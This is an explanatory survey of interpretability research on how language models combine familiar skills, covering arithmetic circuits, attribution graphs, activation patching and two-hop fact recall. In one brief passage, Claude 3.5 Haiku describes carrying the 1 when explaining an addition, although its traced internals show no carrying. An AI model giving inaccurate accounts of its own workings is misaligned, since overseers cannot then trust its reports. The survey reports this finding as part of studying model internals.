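# How language models solve new combinations of familiar tasks, and how much circuit analysis can recover

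## Novel tasks, algorithms and circuits

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Through training, it gains abilities that nobody programmed by hand, such as answering questions that combine several facts or operations. For instance, a model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it can use a direct link between Dallas and Austin that it learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the inside of the network to find out which of these happens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

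A novel compositional task combines parts a model already handles in a way it was not specifically trained on. The tasks of most interest are those the model cannot have solved by remembering the answer. The idea comes from research on compositional generalization, which *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a robotics paper, describes as generalizing to new combinations of components from training and credits to Lake and Baroni (2018). The definition excludes tasks that require an operation the model lacks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), for example, practice on basic data-structure skills helped little with harder tasks that required skills the model had not practiced.

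### How researchers establish that a task is new

One way to test whether a model can combine facts in a new way is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained several existing models further on the separate facts, and for 243 of the triplets they held back the question that combines them, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" No document states the answer to these questions, so a model that answers correctly without writing out its reasoning must have combined the two facts internally. The models recalled the single facts perfectly but did no better than chance on the combined questions. However, they often succeeded when one fact was invented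 and the other came from their original training. Balesni and colleagues warn that teaching facts artificially can make a capable model look incapable, which is a concern for any test that uses invented facts.

Another approach keeps familiar material and changes the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treated a task as a function whose output depends on the input and on a set of background conditions, called a world. In the default world, 25 + 16 is 41. In base 9, where a carry happens at nine, the same digits add up to 42. The general procedure is the same in both, so a model that has learned it should do about equally well in each. Wu and colleagues built eleven such tasks, including a version of Python that counts list positions from one and a chess opening with knights and bishops swapped. They also added simpler checks that the model had understood the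 changed condition. The models they tested, including GPT-4, beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals. However, base-9 sums do appear in existing text, and Wu and colleagues do not guarantee that their variants were absent from the training data.

When a question combines real facts, a model can sometimes reach the right answer through a shortcut that skips the intended steps. For example, to answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But many pages mention Johansson and the United States together for reasons unrelated to sport, and a model could answer correctly from that association alone. A stricter test therefore keeps only questions whose subject and answer never occur together in the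 training text. This test depends on a reliable search of that text, and Balesni and colleagues regard the difficulty of filtering documents at that scale as a reason for caution about earlier results.

The easiest safeguard against memorized answers is to write new questions. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and left the answers out of the forum post so that later models would not train on them. To answer one of them, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* also uses new questions about facts that models already know, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Probably nobody had combined these facts in that order before.

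Outsiders can only assume that a task is new to a frontier model, because nobody outside the laboratory that trained it can search its training data. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 are public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched its later training data and a one-percent sample of its initial training text for reworded equivalents of test questions. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They also trained models on equivalents of some items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, at a rate of duplication similar to the one they had estimated in real data. Accuracy on the benchmark's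 other items rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

Novelty is therefore a matter of degree. A model cannot have memorized an answer that depends on an invented fact. It also cannot have seen an exact copy of a newly written question, but it may have seen many similar ones during training.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text in small units called tokens. A token may be a word or a fragment of one. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers.

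The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back, so that by the end of the stack it is a plain sum:

x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e is the token's starting vector, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the contributions of layer i's two parts. Attention heads produce aᵢ by moving information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head computes a weight for every available position and brings over a weighted blend of the information there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) produces mᵢ by transforming the vector at one position without using information from other positions. The unembedding then converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run through these steps, from input to next-token prediction.

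Suppose the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At the start, the vector at "Tower" reflects only that word. In the early layers, attention heads can copy information from "Eiffel" to this position, so that the vector represents a particular monument. MLPs can then add stored facts about the monument. Balesni and colleagues summarise earlier research as locating such facts mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. In a later layer, an attention head at the final "of" can copy information about the city from the "Tower" position, and the unembedding then gives "Paris" the highest score. This outline is simplified, since many heads and MLPs share each step in a real model.

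The order of a model's layers matters for combining facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" in one forward pass, a model must identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. If the link from Lennon to Ono is stored only in layers before those that identify Lennon, the model can't use it in that pass. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removes this obstacle. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the input to the next forward pass, so the early layers can use it to look up Ono.

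Some recent models, called looped transformers, run the vectors through the same layers several times in a single pass, rather than once. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 steps. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* that OpenAI uses looping in part of Astra. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

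### Outputs, algorithms and components

People who say they know how a model solves a problem may mean different things. They may know what it outputs, for example that it answers 95 when given 36 + 59, and how often it gets such sums right. They may know which algorithm it follows, meaning a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. Or they may know which heads and MLPs, in which layers, carry out the computation. *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition of an algorithm from Turing and Knuth. It connects the three-part division to the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels of analysis.

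Knowing which task a system performs does not tell us which algorithm it uses. A schoolchild adding 36 and 59 in columns adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. A shopkeeper might round instead, adding 36 and 60 to get 96 and then subtracting 1. Both get 95, and both methods work for every pair of whole numbers, so correct answers alone cannot show which method was used. The methods differ in their intermediate values, since the child carries a 1 and never reaches 96, while the shopkeeper reaches 96 and, in this sum, carries nothing. Mistakes can hint at the method, as when a child forgets the carry and answers 85, but a system that makes no mistakes does not provide this evidence.

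An algorithm does not determine which components implement it, either. Two networks could both add column by column but store the carry in different layers. Networks also differ in the algorithms they learn for the same task. Eberle and colleagues cite work in which researchers found that transformers had learned more than one procedure for modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face.

### Reading a network and intervening in it

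To find an intermediate value inside a network, researchers first need to know what form it might take. They use the word "feature" for a direction or unit in the model's activity that stands for a recognisable property or concept, such as "a city in France". A single artificial neuron often does not correspond to a single feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks. They found that these networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition.

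Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the active feature. If two features are active together at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this interference, which is less of a problem when features are sparse, meaning rarely active at once. Because features can share dimensions in this way, a single neuron in a large model may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions spread across many neurons, and some of their diagrams, such as attribution graphs, show how features influence one another on one prompt.

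The simplest way to read a middle layer is the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to that layer's output as if it were the last layer. In an Eiffel Tower example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 vector at "Tower". In a workshop they ran, a philosophy student gave a small Llama model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high in several middle layers, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible readings on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that a feature may be represented differently in different layers.

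The student's "steward" was present in the middle of the network, but even a perfect readout could not show whether it helped produce "co", because information can sit in the residual stream without any later layer using it. To find out whether the model uses the information, one has to change it and see whether the output changes.

Activation patching overwrites some of a model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". It then runs the Colosseum sentence again, with the vector at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. Using the layer-20 vector at "Tower" changed the answer from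 "Rome" to "Paris", so in that setting this vector was enough to switch the answer. If the answer hadn't changed, the relevant information would have been somewhere else. A single swap is little evidence about the model as a whole, so researchers normally repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

The same test would distinguish the child's method from the shopkeeper's. Suppose a readout finds the value 96 inside a network that is adding 36 and 59. The 96 could be a by-product that the network doesn't use to get its answer. To check, we can replace it with the 76 that arises when the network adds 16 and 59, and leave everything else unchanged. If the network rounds 59 to 60 and then subtracts 1, it will now answer 75.

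In ablation, researchers neutralise part of a model's activity and see what stops working. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do this, including replacing the activity with zero, its average over many inputs, random values, or its value on some other input. The last of these, resample ablation, is so similar to patching that Heimersheim and Nanda give the two as names for one technique. The choice of replacement affects what a result means. A component may never output zero in ordinary use, so setting it to zero may break the model as much by giving later layers unusual input as by removing information. An average keeps the component's usual level and removes only what was specific to the prompt.

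Researchers use many such tests to assemble a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour. They usually check the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when run without the rest of the model. If the full model gives "Paris" a much higher score than "Rome" and the circuit alone keeps nearly all of that difference, the circuit is faithful on that prompt. Researchers compute faithfulness in different ways and disagree about how much it shows. High faithfulness is evidence about components, but identifying the algorithm also requires working out what each component computes and showing that changing an intermediate value changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

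## Adding two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95 when given 36 + 59. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published two linked papers on how it does so. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to addition and other behaviours.

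Adding two numbers below 100 is not a very novel task, because there are only 10,000 such pairs and a model could have memorized many of the answers. But the small number of pairs makes addition useful for studying mechanisms, because researchers can run all of them and record exactly when each part of the network is active.

### How to build an attribution graph

Because single neurons often lack one clear meaning, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, the features' activity aₖ and the imitated MLP output ŷₖ are:

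aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

The transcoder learns the matrices E and D, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes differences between ŷₖ and the real MLP's output, and also penalizes activating many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The replacement model keeps the original attention heads but uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs. It only roughly matches the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To get an exact match on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms, which are the differences between the real MLPs' outputs and the transcoder's. Because the error terms guarantee the match, it is not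 evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

They also freeze the attention patterns. That is, they record how much weight each head gives to each token position when the original model reads the prompt, and they hold those weights fixed. They do the same for a step that rescales the vectors. Each feature's threshold is then the only nonlinear step left, so the direct influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

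influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

For example, if a feature has activity 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to the later feature's input. The later feature's total input is the sum of such influences from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these influences for one prompt.

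Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the parts that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles. In one graph, they merged three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

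The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers set a group of features in the original model to, say, the negative of its normal activity. If the graph is right, the later features and the answer should change as it predicts. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from these successes.

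### Two pathways to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, the calculation splits into parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another pathway computes the exact last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup" feature for that combination, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. The pathways combine near the end of the network. A rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

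This method differs from both the schoolchild's and the shopkeeper's. The model seems to have memorized the addition table for single digits, as many people do, but nothing in the published graph corresponds to carrying a 1. The estimate of the sum's size already covers the tens.

A network needs lookup features, which detect particular combinations of inputs, as an intermediate step before it can represent the sum in general. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is f(first number) + g(second number), where each amount depends on only one of the numbers. Suppose a single feature could detect every sum of 5 from this input. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) would both be above the threshold. The same four amounts also make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these would be above the threshold too, and the feature would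 wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

Interventions mostly confirmed the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the same last digit as 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway. These experiments are good evidence that the pathways are separate, but they are not enough to predict the model's exact answer after an intervention.

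To check whether 36 + 59 was a special case, the researchers looked at the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. They kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. They found the same structure. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Almost no features represented the complete answer until the very last layers.

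When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the algorithm it uses.

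### Addition inside other tasks

The lookup feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period started at minute 6 and the earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number to predict was 45. In a table of costs, the entry after $26,880 was $35,820, about $9,000 higher. In a list of academic references, the feature was active just before the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960 and published one volume a year, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

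Lindsey and colleagues tested the *Polymer* example by replacing the 6 + 9 lookup feature with the one for 9 + 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to add. The *Polymer* example is closer to a new combination of familiar tasks than 36 + 59 is, because the model has to combine facts about a journal with arithmetic. However, that volume and year may have appeared together many times in its training data. The researchers do not know how the model determines, across different kinds of text, that addition is needed and which numbers to add.

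A sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continued with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted 9 as an answer, but they also fed features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which represent the type of expression, favoured using 9 in the multiplication over giving it as the answer.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, reuses addition in a similar way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle and could in principle have moved six steps around it.

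The evidence comes from patching experiments, in which Feucht and colleagues copied activity from questions about months into ordinary sums. They copied only the activity along a small set of directions in the residual stream that they had found to carry the result. The model then gave the expected number, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and it never gave a month. When they patched from questions the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it still produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. The model had therefore often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month.

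### Many heuristics or one rotation

Before the Anthropic papers, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. They studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, and used activation patching to find the parts that affect the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs from the middle layers onwards produce the answer there. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

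About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high, and many of these respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number or a particular last digit. These small contributions add up to give 158 the highest score, though no single neuron determines the answer.

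Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. When they ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. One reason accuracy didn't fall further is that several rules support each answer. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

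These results show that the neurons matter on the problems their rules describe, but they are weaker evidence that the model has no general procedure. Researchers chose the categories by eye, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, and a complete set of last-digit and range rules would get every sum right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they found that the vector for a number combines a straight line, along which the number grows, with several circles. On each circle, the number returns to its starting point after a fixed period T of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, so they describe the whole as a generalized helix:

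helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here a is the number and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. With numbers in this form, a model can add by rotating, as on a clock face. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees, the same place as 6, and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the place of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the place of 95. An error of 2 degrees on that circle would change the answer by one, but on the circle with period 10 it would take an error of about 18 degrees. Using several circles therefore protects the answer against noise.

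To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the first number's actual vector. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual vector and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression with the same number of dimensions. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

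Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that performs the addition. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). They infer the rotation from the MLPs' inputs and outputs. The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods used together.

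The heuristic and clock accounts overlap. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a last-digit rule, and because its activity repeats every ten units, it also marks a position on the circle with period 10. The Anthropic researchers report that many of the features they found act as simple heuristics, and that together the features resemble high- and low-precision versions of the clock method.

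Feucht and colleagues provide the most direct link. They found 28 neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that help add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into separate groups that each compute the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The researchers identified the circles using only ordinary sums, then changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours by altering its position on those circles. The changes had to be ten times the normal strength, which suggests that the model also relies on something else.

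Other evidence suggests that rotation is an incomplete explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and these do not fit a description based on circles. Finding circles is also not enough to show that a model adds by rotating. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), periodic structure is universal in language models' representations of numbers, but in models trained on addition from scratch, this structure depends on how the text is split into tokens.

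The two accounts therefore seem to describe largely the same process at different levels, with the model using circles to represent numbers and neurons to update those representations. The accounts still differ on how much of the addition is done by rules that don't involve circles. It is also unclear whether the model has a general method of addition. Results for numbers below 1,000 cannot settle that, because a collection of separate rules can handle those numbers almost as well as an algorithm can.

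### Longer numbers and number words

A general method should work the same way whatever the length of the numbers. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, with every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. They patched each attention head and compared which heads mattered. The problems fell into three groups: those with numbers of equal length, those where one number has a single digit, and all others. The important heads were similar within each group but differed sharply between groups. Accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer.

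Sun and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it does not fully support their claim that the algorithm changes. They patched only attention heads, assuming that heads carry out the algorithm, but Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the arithmetic in other models. Also, each digit is a separate token in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model in the same family. If the same is true of Gemma-2-2b, its heads have to collect information from different positions when the lengths of the numbers change, even if the method of adding stays the same.

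Failure on longer numbers is better evidence against a general method. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) compares two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. A simple readout of the model's activity recovered the last digit of the sum in 12.7% of cases for the plain version and 84.8% for a modified one. The modified version's accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits, so a model can represent part of the answer well without following a rule that extends to new lengths.

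Transformers can learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained only on multiplication, that carries when its output has a space before each digit. The model stores the carry for each digit in the space before it. The paper attributes the difference from large language models to training data, since ordinary text never forces a model to carry systematically.

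Models also have to add numbers written in words. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) extracted circuits for ten tasks from five open models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored every connection by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 2.5%. They then tested how well each task's circuit performed the other tasks. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar. Spelling out an expression in words used a noticeably different circuit from calculating it, although the input was the same. Arithmetic circuits and circuits for language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", performed poorly on each other's tasks.

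This suggests that models have arithmetic machinery they can use across different kinds of text, which fits the *Polymer* example. It is less certain that this machinery is separate from language, because Kisako and colleagues used only one method to extract circuits and mainly tested the first token of each answer. They also point out that two circuits can share few connections and still depend on the same important ones. Circuit size matters too, since with the top 2.5% of connections, Llama-3.1-8B's circuit for spelling out expressions could also do a fair amount of calculation.

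### What attribution graphs miss

Attribution graphs suit addition because MLPs do most of the computation and attention heads mainly deliver the numbers. The graphs freeze attention patterns, so they don't show how the model chooses what to attend to, which is the main question in some other tasks. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that a head found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when the model correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

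Error terms are another gap because they influence other parts of the graph, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out why the model refused. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons instead of an imitation of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness on a test of matching verbs to subjects. This challenges the assumption that neurons are too tangled to use, although one grammatical task is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

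The transcoder may also reproduce the MLPs' outputs through a different computation from the one the MLPs perform. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read but hides a process that the real model may use. When the researchers disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

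Each graph covers only one prompt. The transcoder's fixed weights apply to all prompts, but they include large connections that have no effect because the features they link are never active together. The researchers could interpret the weights for addition because they had narrowed the features to those active on sums, but they still mislabelled several features at first. Working only from examples of text, they labelled a lookup feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5.

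Researchers can test the method independently by applying it to a mechanism they already know. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that this model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year because certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

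Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built the graph for the 1711 sentence. The most influential features favoured larger numbers, and finding them took less manual work than the original study, but they only partly matched the original circuit. Some of the top features favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, whereas the original neurons adjusted to it. One was active only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. Others favoured even numbers or multiples of five, with no clear counterpart in the original circuit, and one fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task. Goodfire had selected the features from a single prompt, and it suggests that combining many prompts might remove some of these distractions and give a circuit closer to the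 original.

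## Chaining two remembered facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prompt, as they did for 36 + 59, and found that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step and, at the same time, uses a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

### Two routes to Austin

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and name-a-capital features then jointly activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features. Both routes raise the score of "Austin" in the same forward pass.

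The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the name-a-capital features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate value, Texas, with California. To find features for California, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt uses.

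If the model had relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas would not have changed the answer. The second step is also not specific to Texas, since it produced the right capital for California. The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes in an ordinary run, because the researchers removed Texas entirely and chose how strongly to activate California. Without the Texas route, the direct link might still have been enough to produce "Austin". This is also a single prompt from a set of published successes, so it can't show how often models compute the middle step.

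### When the second fact comes too early

Each layer runs only once in a forward pass. So if a model stores the link from Lennon to Ono only in layers before those that identify Lennon as the performer of "Imagine", it can't name the performer's spouse without first writing out Lennon's name. It can still answer the two steps correctly as separate questions, because the second question contains Lennon's name.

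The evidence that this happens in large language models comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models with between 32 and 80 layers. To rule out shortcuts, they dropped any question that the model still answered correctly with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

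The researchers read the vectors inside the models with a method called Patchscopes. It copies a vector into a separate prompt where the model is describing a list of names, such as Syria and Samsung, and the model then describes what the vector represents. This can reveal a person or place in early layers where the logit lens does not. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate value (here, Lennon) first appeared at the word "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, and the answer first appeared at the end of the question around layer 17. The order was the same in all six models. Several tests, including one that blocked attention between the two positions, also detected information passing from the first position to the second in at least 78% of the correctly answered questions.

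If the layer-order explanation is right, some failures should disappear when the model can use its early layers again. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This method, which they call back-patching, lets the early layers work on a vector in which the model may already have identified Lennon, without adding outside information. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

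Those figures are best read as upper limits, because the researchers counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. Some of the corrections may be luck, and using the method in practice would require knowing in advance which pair to choose. The timing evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate value appeared later on average in failures than in successes, as the explanation predicts, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

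In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) offer another explanation for the failures. They traced how scores for possible answers build up across layers and positions in prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". They divide the recall of a single fact into four stages, two concerning the entity (Mozart) and two concerning the relation (such as "mother"), and find that two-step failures often come from the last stage, in which the model extracts the answer from the relation. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could fail for either reason on different questions, but the second suggests that adding layers would not correct every failure.

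### Answers without a visible middle step

Biran and colleagues found the intermediate value at the expected position in only 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. In the remaining cases, either the method missed it or the model never computed it. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined this with 18 tasks of the form

answer = g(f(input))

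where f is the first step and g is the second. In one task, the model has to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". Other tasks go from a film to its director to the director's year of birth, from a landmark to its country to the capital, or from a number to that number plus 100 and then to double the result. The prompts contained ten solved examples but never described the steps, because a description might have pushed the model towards computing them one at a time.

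Models often failed combined questions even when they could answer each step separately. Llama 3 3B, the model studied most closely, failed on between 20% and 100% of these questions, depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, but the largest model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version.

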